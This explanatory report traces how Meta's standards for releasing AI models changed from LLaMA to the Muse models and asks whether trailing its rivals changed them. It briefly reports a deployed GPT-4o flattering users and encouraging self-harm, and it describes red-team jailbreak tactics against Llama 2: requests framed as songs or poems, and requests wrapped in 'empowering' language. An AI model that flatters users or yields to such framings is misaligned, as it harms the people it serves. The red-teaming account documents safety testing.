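# Meta's standards for releasing AI models, from LLaMA to Muse, and whether falling behind changed them

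## What is a release standard, and how can caution be measured?

Meta Platforms, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is also one of the main developers of large language models, AI systems that learn from enormous amounts of text and then write, answer questions and produce computer code. In February 2023 Meta released its first well-known model, LLaMA, only to approved researchers. From July of that year it let almost anyone download its models. In April 2026 it launched a flagship model, Muse Spark, that nobody outside the company could download, and since August 2026 it has offered some models for download but not others. Over the same years its best models drew closer to the frontier (the most capable AI models at a given date), fell behind, and drew close again.

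A release standard is the set of tests, conditions and approvals, written or unwritten, that a developer requires before releasing a model. Meta's standard has changed several times. Judging whether trailing its rivals made the company more or less careful requires some vocabulary and a way to measure caution.

### Weights, and two ways to release them

A language model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts these numbers to make the model better at predicting text. The trained numbers are, for practical purposes, the model, so anyone with the file and enough computing power can run it, study it and change it. Muse Spark Open, which Meta announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), has 816 billion parameters, which fit on two high-end Apple desktop computers.

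In a closed release, the developer keeps that file on its own machines, and the public uses the model through an app, a website or an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. In an open-weight release, the developer posts the file for download. Companies and newspapers often call this "open source", but the term is a little loose because the licence may still restrict what people do with the file. Muse Spark Open, for example, comes with limited commercial terms. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company's rulebook for catastrophic risks, also lists more limited stages before closed and open release, which are use by Meta staff only, access for a few vetted outsiders, and a trial on a small percentage of users.

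The difference matters for safety mainly because a developer can take back a closed release but not an open one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. After the company updated its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month, because the copies are on other people's computers.

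Safeguards are also weaker when people can run their own copy of a model. A closed model usually runs behind filters that block dangerous requests, and its developer can watch for misuse and cut off offenders. People running a private copy can leave out the filters, and the developer can't monitor what they do. They can also remove the model's built-in safeguards through further training.

Even so, openness is not necessarily careless. Casper and colleagues identify real benefits, including wider research and less concentration of power. For example, after the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model, independent researchers could do safety work on a system near the frontier. A company may have good reason to think the weights it publishes are harmless, and one that keeps its weights private may do so to charge for access rather than for safety.

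### What a safety test is supposed to find out

Uplift is the extra help a model gives a person with a harmful task, compared with a stated baseline. Suppose two groups of beginners have to fix a leaking tap, one with a manual and the internet, and the other with those and a plumber on the phone. The difference in how well they do is the plumber's uplift. An uplift study of an AI model has the same design, and Meta defines the comparison group as people with existing resources "such as textbooks, the internet, and existing AI models".

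The last item in that definition means that a developer whose models trail the frontier can find very little uplift without having taken any precaution, because its rivals' models already offer similar or better help. But a weaker model with open weights may still add uplift if it helps with dangerous requests that a stronger closed model refuses. A comparison that ignores those refusals will understate the uplift.

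Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model behave harmfully before release. It is good at finding weaknesses, but finding none is weaker evidence that the model is safe, because the testers may have missed some.

Pre-mitigation risk is the danger a model poses before anyone adds safeguards, and residual risk is the danger that remains afterwards. If small children play near an unfenced swimming pool, the chance that one falls in is the pre-mitigation risk. A fence lowers that chance, but some residual risk remains because people sometimes forget to shut the gate.

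The developer of a closed model keeps control of its safeguards. If it releases the weights, anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards, so residual risk can rise back towards pre-mitigation risk. Under its current rules, Meta therefore assumes a stronger attacker when it checks the safeguards on an open-weight model. For a closed model, it considers people who can only send cleverly worded requests. For an open-weight release, it also considers people who can train the model further.

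### Two predictions about a developer that trails

A natural prediction is that a company that has fallen behind will cut corners to catch up. This corner-cutting prediction is supported by mathematical models of AI races, for which *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, 2016) is the usual starting point. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises it, each competing firm has a capability, which represents how quickly it could develop the technology if it took no precautions. Each firm then picks a level of safety, which represents how likely it is to avoid a disaster. A firm that lowers its safety level improves its chance of winning, but its rivals then have reason to lower theirs. This pressure acts on every firm, including the leader. The prediction about laggards needs the further assumption that a laggard will probably lose if it does nothing,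 and so has less to lose by taking risks.

There is little evidence from actual behaviour. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race game in pairs. In each round, players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved them one step forward. Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised their chance of a setback at the end if they won or tied. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead.

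This supports the corner-cutting prediction less firmly than the paper's title suggests. Both preregistered hypotheses failed, and the effect of race position emerged from exploratory analysis afterwards. That effect was just significant at the usual 5 per cent level in one of the two fullest statistical models (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). It also applies only to rounds after both players had chosen Safe. When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the coefficients point the other way, linking a lead to more Unsafe play. There was firmer evidence that players tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. The players also bore the risk themselves, whereas the harm from a badly judged model release would fall largely on other people.

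The rival view, the rising-stakes prediction, is that a trailing developer has less to fear because its models are weaker. On this view, it can reasonably test them lightly and give them away, and it will grow more careful as it approaches the frontier and its models become dangerous. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has described the company's policy in these terms more than once. Dataconomy quotes him from a podcast as saying that Meta would stop open-sourcing its models if a qualitative change in their capabilities made it irresponsible. In July 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, he wrote that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". These are statements of intent from someone with an interest in sounding responsible.

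Each of the two predictions may hold for some sizes of gap between laggard and leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models a race between two states to deploy a risky technology. A laggard that is not very capable, or whose rivalry with the leader is only moderate, holds back from using the technology unless it catches up. A laggard that is fairly close behind a bitter rival will cut corners. The model does not apply directly to Meta, because companies are not states and losing customers to OpenAI is not much like losing a war. But it does suggest that the size of the gap at each release matters, as well as the fact that Meta was behind.

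### Four measures of caution

A company can be careful in one respect and lax in another at the same time, so it makes sense to check each prediction against four things separately: who gets access to a model, what the developer tests before release, how honest its published claims are, and what written rules it must follow.

Access is the easiest sign of caution to observe but probably the hardest to interpret, because of the commercial motives already mentioned. A closed release limits what can go wrong, whatever the reason for it, but it is weak evidence that the company was worried.

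The value of testing depends largely on which version of the model the testers had, how hard they tried, whether outsiders took part, and whether anyone could still have stopped the release when the results came in. If a company tests only the finished version, which is trained to refuse harmful requests, it learns little about what a determined person with the weights could get the model to do. Meta now typically assesses a version without safety mitigations, and before an open release it gives the model extra training in the dangerous subject to find the upper limit of what it can do. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta announced these rules together with a preparedness report on Muse Spark, a published account of the model's catastrophic-risk tests, its safeguards and the decision to release it.

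Honest claims are part of a release standard because customers, researchers and governments judge a model partly by what its developer publishes about it. A company that misreports what a model can do also misreports what it might do wrong. Most claims about ability rest on benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. Developers can tune a model to the popular benchmarks until its scores overstate its general ability, a practice known in the field as "benchmaxxing". Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) addresses this concern by comparing two models on the kinds of task Meta had concentrated on in the last stage of training and on tasks it had not targeted. It reports that the larger model, Muse Wonder Full, did better on the untargeted tasks than the smaller model's results would predict. This is the right sort of comparison to publish, but Meta chose both sets of tasks, so an outsider would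 want to repeat it.

Written rules give outsiders a standard to hold a company to. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, lists Meta among twelve companies whose published policies provide for accountability and for updates. Meta's first version dates from February 2025, two years after LLaMA, and the second from April 2026. How much these rules constrain Meta depends on which models they cover. According to the change log in the 2026 version, the 2025 rules defined frontier AI as models exceeding the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Read literally, that excluded any model that trailed its rivals, including Meta's own when it lagged. Meta also wrote the rules itself, including the risk levels at which it must act, and it can rewrite them.

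Some measures separate the two predictions better than others. If Meta gave away its models and tested them lightly while it was behind, one side could call that haste and the other a sensible response to weak models. Meta's claims about its models are better evidence. A weak model can justify a shorter safety test, but not an inflated score or skipping a test that the company's own rules required. A company under pressure to look competitive also has an obvious motive to inflate its scores.

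A release can be cautious by one measure and lax by another, as an invented example shows. A company releases two models, Aspen and Birch. It keeps Aspen's weights private, tests the model for a weekend, and advertises a benchmark score earned by a specially tuned version that customers never get. It publishes Birch's weights, but only after four months of red teaming and an uplift study, and it reports the failures along with the successes. Aspen's release is stricter on access but looser on testing and honesty. If the company's written policy covers only models above a certain size, and Birch falls below it, Birch's release is the looser one on written rules, because the company was not obliged to do those four months of work and won't be next time.

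### Meta's releases, 2023 to 2026

Access is the only measure that can be shown in a table. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* describes Muse Spark (*Introducing Muse Spark*) as Meta's first model without open weights. At launch, Meta offered API access only to selected partners, and Fortune (2026) pointed out that this made Muse Spark more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Meta updated the model to Muse Spark 1.1 in July (*Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*) and to Muse Spark 1.3 in early September (Wheatley, 2026, *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI*).

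By then Meta had begun publishing weights again. Fortune (2026) reported the August launch of Muse Glimmer, models small enough to run on a laptop. Their size is 30 billion parameters (Constellation Research, *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*). The October release is the open version of Muse Spark 1.2 (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026). Kitson (2026) notes in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta wants to keep the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary.

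| Model | Date | Parameters | Form of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | February 2023 | 7 to 65 billion | Weights for approved researchers, non-commercial licence |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 7 to 70 billion | Open weights, most commercial use allowed |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 8 and 70 billion | Open weights |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 8 to 405 billion | Open weights |
| Llama 3.2 | September 2024 | 1 to 90 billion | Open weights |
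| Llama 3.3 | December 2024 | 70 billion | Open weights |
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | April 2025 | 109 and 400 billion | Open weights |
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | – | Closed: Meta's app and website, API for selected partners |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July 2026 | – | Closed |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August 2026 | 30 billion | Open weights |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Early September 2026 | – | Closed |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October 2026 | – | Closed: Meta's API and its coding product, Muse Code |
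| Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | 816 billion | Open weights, limited commercial terms |

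## How far behind the frontier was Meta at each release?

Meta has trailed the frontier at every major release since LLaMA, but the gap has varied widely rather than growing steadily. Meta was well behind in 2023 and nearly level in July 2024. It was then far behind for about a year and a half, until Muse Spark in April 2026, and by October 2026 it was close to the leaders again.

One way to measure the gap is to count the months Meta took to match a score that a rival had already reached. Another is to count how many points Meta's new model scored below the leader on the day it came out. The two measures can give quite different impressions of the same model.

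### Llama 3.1 405B, measured both ways

Both calculations need a single scale that covers old and new models. The research group Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines over 42 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* page. The group sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, and scores other models relative to those two.

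OpenAI released GPT-4, which scores 126.2, on 14 March 2023. Thirteen months later, Meta released Llama 3 70B, which scores 122.6. Meta first passed GPT-4's score with Llama 3.1 405B, which scores 129.0 and was released on 23 July 2024, a lag of 16 months.

Now points. On 23 July 2024 the highest-scoring model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130.0. Llama 3.1 405B was one point behind it.

Both figures are right because the best score rose by less than four points between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A company could therefore match GPT-4 more than a year late and still be almost level with the models on sale. That stopped being possible in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.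 A six-point gap is a year of progress at the older rate but only about five months at the newer one.

These scores are imprecise. The 90 per cent interval for Llama 3.1 405B runs from 124.7 to 130.8, and an earlier edition of the index scored it at 127.7, which would make the gap 2.3 points. The model can safely be described as about level with the leader, but the scores are not precise enough to put it one point behind.

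The table applies both measures to Meta's main releases. Its last column gives the time since a rival first scored at least as high as the new Meta model, not the time Meta took to match GPT-4. The LLaMA row and the months for Llama 2 come from the earlier edition, because the current data leave out models from before 2023.

| Meta model | Released | Score | Leader that day | Points behind | Months behind |
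|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | February 2023 | 109.0 | GPT-3.5, 118.6 | 9.6 | 14 |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 113.6 | GPT-4, 126.2 | 12.6 | 16 |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 122.6 | GPT-4 Turbo, 127.6 | 5.0 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 129.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 133.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 144.6 | 11.6 | 7 |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | 152.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 158.6 | 6.0 | 5 |
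| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | 154.3 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | 155.2 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | 7.3 | 6 |

Small differences in score can change the figures in the months column considerably. Muse Spark 1.2 scored less than a tenth of a point above OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, a model from December 2025. If it had scored just below that model, its lag would be eight months instead of six.

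### 2023 to July 2024: catching up

GPT-4 came out 18 days after LLaMA and raised the frontier by more than seven points. Llama 2 was further behind the leader than LLaMA had been. Meta then closed most of the gap in a year, partly because it improved quickly and partly because its rivals slowed down.

How complete that recovery was depends on the index. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, and also found that Meta's 405-billion-parameter model took more than a year to replicate GPT-4. But it found that Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had made significant advances over GPT-4 by then, so on those tasks Meta had caught up with an old model but was still behind the current ones.

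SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, puts Meta even further behind. It averages four benchmarks, with the best result of each era set to 100. On that scale Llama 2 70B scored 39.9 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7, whereas Epoch AI rates Llama 2 about level with the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. SemiAnalysis says Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 86, only closed the gap to GPT-3.5 Turbo. One bad result can greatly change an average of four tests, so Epoch AI's broader composite is probably the better guide to general ability. Still, "near parity" in mid-2024 describes average performance, and Meta's best model was clearly weaker at some kinds of work.

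The measured gap also depends on whether the tests are public or private. *How far behind are open models?* compared open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Open models trailed by roughly 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and by 8 to 10 months on the private ones, whose questions developers can't see. One likely reason is that public questions end up in training data. If so, indices built largely on public tests somewhat overstate the Llama models' performance.

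### September 2024 to April 2026: falling behind

It is tempting to date Meta's fall to Llama 4, but the gap opened earlier. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, appeared on 12 September 2024, seven weeks after Llama 3.1 405B, and turned a one-point gap into one of nearly eight. By the eve of Llama 4's release it had grown to almost 16 points. Llama 4 Maverick reduced it to 11.6. (That score is for the model people could download, and not for the special version behind Meta's advertised leaderboard result.)

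Llama 4 improved on Meta's previous best but still fell well short of the frontier. Much of the shortfall came from the lack of a reasoning model. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best model without reasoning, scored only 4.6 points above Maverick, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, scored another seven points above GPT-4.5. Meta had no reasoning model until Muse Spark, as Kahn (2026) notes in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*.

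The gap was widest during the year in which Meta released no new flagship. On 7 April 2026 its best model was still Maverick, and the leader, GPT-5.4 Pro, was 25.5 points ahead. A rival had first reached Maverick's score 19 months earlier. A table of release days omits these figures, but they matter for judging decisions Meta made between releases, such as reorganising its AI teams or rewriting its rules.

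To test the corner-cutting and rising-stakes predictions, it is useful to compare Llama 3.1, which Meta released when it was almost level with the frontier, with Llama 2 and Llama 4, which it released when it was about 12 points behind. The last two cases differ somewhat, because Llama 2 was 16 months behind and Llama 4 only seven, though the frontier was moving faster by Llama 4's release in April 2025.

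### April to October 2026: Muse Spark and Muse Wonder

The release of Muse Spark cut Meta's gap with the frontier from 25.5 points to 6. That gap was to GPT-5.4 Pro; Muse Spark was 3.9 points behind the cheaper, standard version of GPT-5.4. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap widened to more than 9 points.

The recovery was also uneven. Kahn reports that on Meta's own figures Muse Spark beat its rivals on HealthBench Hard, a health benchmark, with 42.8 per cent. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level scientific reasoning, it scored 89.5 per cent, below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 94.3. Meta acknowledged that the model was weaker at coding and long autonomous tasks. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) found the same weakness on GDPval-AA, its test of real-world work tasks, which rated Muse Spark at 1,427 and GPT-5.4 at 1,676.

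Epoch AI's data end in August 2026. For later months, the best guide is the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis computes from tests it runs itself. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current version as nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. This version gives much more weight than older indices did to long practical tasks, such as fixing software or producing a set of business documents from thousands of files.

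Artificial Analysis also keeps changing the tests in its index, so scores from different dates can't be compared. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 when Meta released it in September 2026, but it scores 37 on a later version of the index. Only the gap between models on the same version means much, and even that depends somewhat on which tests that version uses.

With that caution, the gap narrowed at every step from July to October:

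- In July, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) had Meta at 51 and Claude Fable 5 at 60.
- In August, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) had Meta at 54 and Claude Opus 5 at 61. That tied Meta with SpaceXAI for third place among US developers.
- In September, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) had Meta at 62 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 66. Only selected partners had the version that scored 62, and the one on general sale scored 61.
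- In October, Chen (2026), in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, reported 56 for Muse Wonder Full, the stronger of Meta's two new models, and 58 for Claude Opus 5.5.

Other companies were catching up too. In mid-July Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers Moonshot AI and Z.ai had come within single digits of first place since early June.

Artificial Analysis titled its September report "Meta reaches the frontier", which is a little generous for a model four or five points behind. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, went further. He said that Muse Spark 1.3 could compete with Claude Fable 5.1, that it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at writing code, and that it was better than any Chinese model then available. On the overall index, the version on general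 sale tied with GPT-5.6 Sol and was one point above Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

Muse Wonder has a better claim to being at the frontier. Muse Wonder Full came within two points of the leader, tied with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored 53. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert similarly ranked the Muse Wonder models behind only Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks, and about level with GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

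Muse Wonder Full's results on individual benchmarks were mixed. Riley (2026) reports in *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* that it passed 13.1 per cent of the tasks in a demanding legal benchmark, compared with 8.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, its closest rival. On SWE-Marathon, which tests work on long software projects, it scored 57.5 per cent to 46.3 for Opus 5.5. But Opus 5.5 won by 70.5 to 59 on ProgramBench, which requires rebuilding a complete program from scratch, and also led on a health benchmark and on operating a computer. Meta warns in its model card that its runs of competing models were best-effort, with prompts and tools that may not have suited them, and that the SWE-Marathon figures are not a controlled comparison. The two-point gap on the Artificial Analysis index is therefore stronger evidence than any of Meta's wins on individual tests.

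The top models were nearly level when Meta released Muse Wonder. On 28 October, 16 days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place on a new version of the index.

### Muse Spark Open and the Chinese open-weight models

For people who want to download a model, the relevant frontier is the best open-weight model. Meta held that position in July 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B scored more than three points higher on Epoch AI's index than the best earlier open-weight model, Qwen2-72B from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B matched Llama 3.1's score in September, DeepSeek-V3 passed it in December, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was almost 11 points ahead by January 2025. Llama 4 Maverick, released that April, was still nearly seven points below R1.

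Muse Spark Open, released in October 2026, partly closed this gap. Meta called it the most capable US open-weight model to date, a description that leaves out Chinese models. According to The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026), Meta also claimed that the model rivals leading Chinese ones and in some cases outperforms them. In Meta's own results, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Meta发布“美国最强”开放权重模型* (2026), the model led on JobBench and on MCP-Atlas, a test of using software tools, but trailed Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on coding in a terminal, long software projects and GDPval-AA.

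Muse Spark Open was behind both Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 overall. Aleinikov (2026), in *Muse Spark Open vs GLM 5.3 vs Kimi K3*, gives the Artificial Analysis scores as 39 for Muse Spark Open, 44 for Kimi K3 and 45 for GLM-5.3. Both Chinese models were already old by the standards of the field, since Kimi K3 dates from 16 July and GLM-5.3 from 18 August. Muse Spark Open came out about three months after Kimi K3 and still didn't match it.

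Lambert thinks the release still mattered. He estimates that the gap between the best US and Chinese open-weight models roughly halved that week. Excluding Muse Spark Open and the US company Reflection's Beam, he counts more than twenty Chinese open-weight models better than the best Western one. He also thinks Muse Spark Open is probably Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, which lowered its score on the index by about one point. If he is right, Meta trailed the Chinese open-weight models mainly because of which model it chose to open, since Muse Wonder Full had scored 56 on the same firm's index three days earlier.

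## Why did Meta move from research-only access to open release in 2023?

In February 2023 Meta gave LLaMA only to researchers it had approved. The model's weights then leaked, and two US senators accused the company of putting a powerful tool in the hands of bad actors. Meta still loosened access in July, when it let almost anyone download Llama 2 and build products with it, but it tested Llama 2 far more thoroughly than it had tested LLaMA.

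### LLaMA, for researchers only

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Meta explained in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) that few researchers had the computing power to study the largest models, which held back work on bias, toxic language and false claims. Smaller models would let more researchers do this work.

However, Meta limited the models to non-commercial research and decided on access case by case to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". Academics, people in government and civil society, and industry laboratories could apply. Applicants gave Meta an email address and could download the files once the company had vetted the applicants, according to NZ Herald.

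*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), the paper that came with the release, reports tests of the models for toxicity, bias and truthfulness. Each model completed about 100,000 prompts, and an automatic scorer rated the results from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more toxic. The largest model averaged 0.128, which rose to 0.141 when the prompt asked for a polite and respectful answer. On a test of stereotypes, LLaMA was a little less biased overall than OpenAI's GPT-3 (66.6 to 67.2, where lower is better), but more biased about religion (79.0 to 73.3). On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 57 per cent of LLaMA's answers were true, about twice GPT-3's 28 per cent.

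The researchers wrote that these tests were "not sufficient to fully understand the risks". They reported no red teaming and no tests of whether LLaMA could help with fraud, hacking or weapons. Meta had not trained the model to refuse such requests either. LLaMA was a base model, trained only to continue a piece of text, so it would continue the opening of a scam email like any other text. These gaps mattered less while only vetted researchers had the weights.

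### The leak and the senators' letter

Research-only access lasted a week. On 3 March, somebody posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and copies spread quickly, CyberScoop reported. The link led to a torrent, a file-sharing method in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to each other, so there was no central copy to delete. Someone also proposed adding the link to Meta's code page.

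The arrangement had always been fragile because it relied on every approved person to keep the files private, and one leak was enough to end Meta's control permanently. After the leak, LLaMA was in practice an open-weight model, although businesses still had no permission to use it.

On 6 June Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and the senior Republican of the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, sent Mark Zuckerberg nine questions and gave Meta nine days to answer (U.S. Senate letter, 2023). They asked what assessment, if any, Meta had made of the risk that the weights would spread, how many researchers it had approved and by what criteria, what it had done since the leak to track misuse, and whether it had considered offering access through an API instead. They also asked whether Meta had any policy on when a model is too capable, or too large, to make public.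 Meta published its first rules of that kind in February 2025.

The senators' main charge was that Meta "appears to have failed to conduct any meaningful risk assessment" before the release. They pointed out that the paper and its documentation did not discuss the consequences of the model becoming public, and that OpenAI had published much more about GPT-4. They also noted that ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone posing as a person's son and asking for money, while LLaMA wrote it.

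The senators' claims about the documentation were well supported, but they offered little evidence of harm. Three months after the leak, their examples of LLaMA in use were Alpaca, a Stanford chatbot that its makers had taken down after it gave incorrect and troubling answers, and people automating Tinder conversations. The senators also accepted that open models can help outsiders find flaws and can stop a few companies from dominating the field.

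VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to an open approach. About a week later, VentureBeat covered reports that Meta was preparing a version for commercial use.

### Llama 2's licence

Meta released that version, Llama 2, on 18 July 2023, six weeks after the letter. It was free for research and business use, and people could get it from Microsoft, Amazon and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They still had to give Meta their contact details and accept a licence, but no longer had to be researchers.

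Axios' *Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use* (2023) called the terms a "partial open source license", mainly because of two restrictions. First, any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in June 2023, the month before the release, needed separate permission, which Meta could refuse at its sole discretion. A start-up that passed 700 million later would not need to ask. Fortune (2023) noted that this clause was at odds with the altruistic tone of the announcement. Second, the licence barred everyone from using Llama 2 or its output to improve any other large language model. Both restrictions make the model less useful to Meta's competitors without making it safer.

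Meta put the safety conditions in a separate document, the *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, which the licence made binding. Users agreed not to use Llama 2 for military purposes, weapons, illegal drugs, malware, fraud, disinformation, spam or many other purposes. They also agreed to tell their own customers about any known dangers of what they built.

A company with lawyers and a reputation to protect will probably obey such a list, but a fraudster with a private copy can ignore it. Enforcement was weak across the industry, even for closed models. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that all ten leading developers Stanford researchers examined in 2023 published their rules on use, but only three disclosed how they enforced them.

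### How Meta tested Llama 2

Meta published each size of Llama 2 in two forms, a base model like LLaMA and a version for conversation called Llama 2-Chat. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) describes how Meta's researchers trained the chat version to be safer. Annotators first wrote prompts that might draw out a harmful answer, along with good answers for the model to imitate. They then compared several of the model's answers and picked the safest. The researchers trained a second model to predict those choices, and trained Llama 2-Chat to produce answers that the second model rated highly. Finally, they put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of a hostile prompt, and trained the model to give the resulting answer without the instruction.

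More than 350 people took part in the red teaming, including Meta employees, contractors and staff from outside firms. Some were specialists in areas such as cybersecurity, election fraud and civil rights. Testers worked in small teams, each focused on one type of harm or one method of attack, and rated the risk of the model's answers after each conversation. One tester found that early versions would write almost anything if asked for a song or poem. Another had most success hiding a request in positive, "empowering" language. Meta used these conversations as training data, then sent the testers the next version.

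To track progress, the researchers counted how many successful attacks an expert tester could write in an hour. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the number fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds, so the time needed to break the model rose from about half an hour to more than two hours. That is a real improvement, but two hours is not long for someone with a serious purpose, and they can share a successful prompt with everyone.

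The finished models then faced about 2,000 hostile prompts. Three people rated each answer, and the majority decided whether it broke the safety rules. Touvron and colleagues report that Llama 2-Chat broke them about as often as ChatGPT and the leading open models, or less often. They warn that the rules they used as a yardstick probably favoured their own model. The automatic tests gave these results for the largest versions:

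| Model | True and informative answers (TruthfulQA) | Toxic answers (ToxiGen) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 48.7% | 21.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, base | 50.2% | 24.6% |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 64.1% | 0.01% |
| ChatGPT | 78.5% | 0.20% |

Llama 2's base model was slightly more toxic than LLaMA. Meta had chosen not to filter toxic text out of the training data, partly because a model trained on hate speech is better at detecting it. The researchers warned that the base models needed significant safety training before anyone deployed them. But Meta published those weights too, so anyone could download a version of Llama 2 that had not been trained to refuse requests. The paper reports no test of how easily further training could remove the chat version's refusals.

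Its account of the most serious risks is very short. The researchers checked whether the models could help people produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and called the findings "marginal". They gave no scores and no comparison with what a person could do with a search engine, so a reader can't tell how much extra help they looked for or found. All the red teaming targeted answers in English, although testers tried prompts in other languages.

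Even with these gaps, the testing was a big advance on LLaMA's, which had consisted of a few automatic benchmarks. It also affected what Meta released. The company published results for a fourth size of Llama 2, with 34 billion parameters, but held back the weights. Meta explained in a footnote that it was delaying this version "due to a lack of time to sufficiently red team".

This is an early, though modest, case of a developer postponing a finished model on safety grounds. Nothing in the paper suggests that the testers had found a special danger. The 34-billion-parameter chat model was the most truthful of the four sizes, at 67.2 per cent, and almost never toxic. Its rate of rule-breaking was 4.45 per cent, close to the 3.88 per cent of Falcon, a rival open model. Meta cannot have thought it too capable to release, since it released the larger 70-billion-parameter model on schedule. Meta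 seems to have required enough red teaming for each size separately. Following that rule did Meta little harm, because customers had three other sizes to choose from.

### Why Meta opened up

Meta's leaders were discussing open release before LLaMA came out. The New York Times (2023) describes a debate in January 2023, in which the legal and policy teams warned Zuckerberg that people with bad intentions might use an open model and that Meta would be blamed. Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, added that openness could attract regulators. She was right, as the senators' letter came five months later, and in October President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to investigate the risks of models with widely available weights, GZERO Media reports. Given this debate, the senators were probably wrong to suggest that Meta had given little thought to misuse, though the LLaMA paper included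 no misuse tests despite the warnings.

The leak can't fully explain why Meta opened Llama 2, because the January debate came before the leak. The leak also didn't force Meta to open the new model, since only LLaMA's files had leaked and Meta could have kept Llama 2 on its own servers. It did make the next release less risky, because anyone who wanted to misuse an open model already had a fairly similar one. The largest Llama 2 base model scored 68.9 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the largest LLaMA scored 63.4. The leak also showed that a research-only release of downloadable weights doesn't work, so Meta had to choose between opening its models and closing them.

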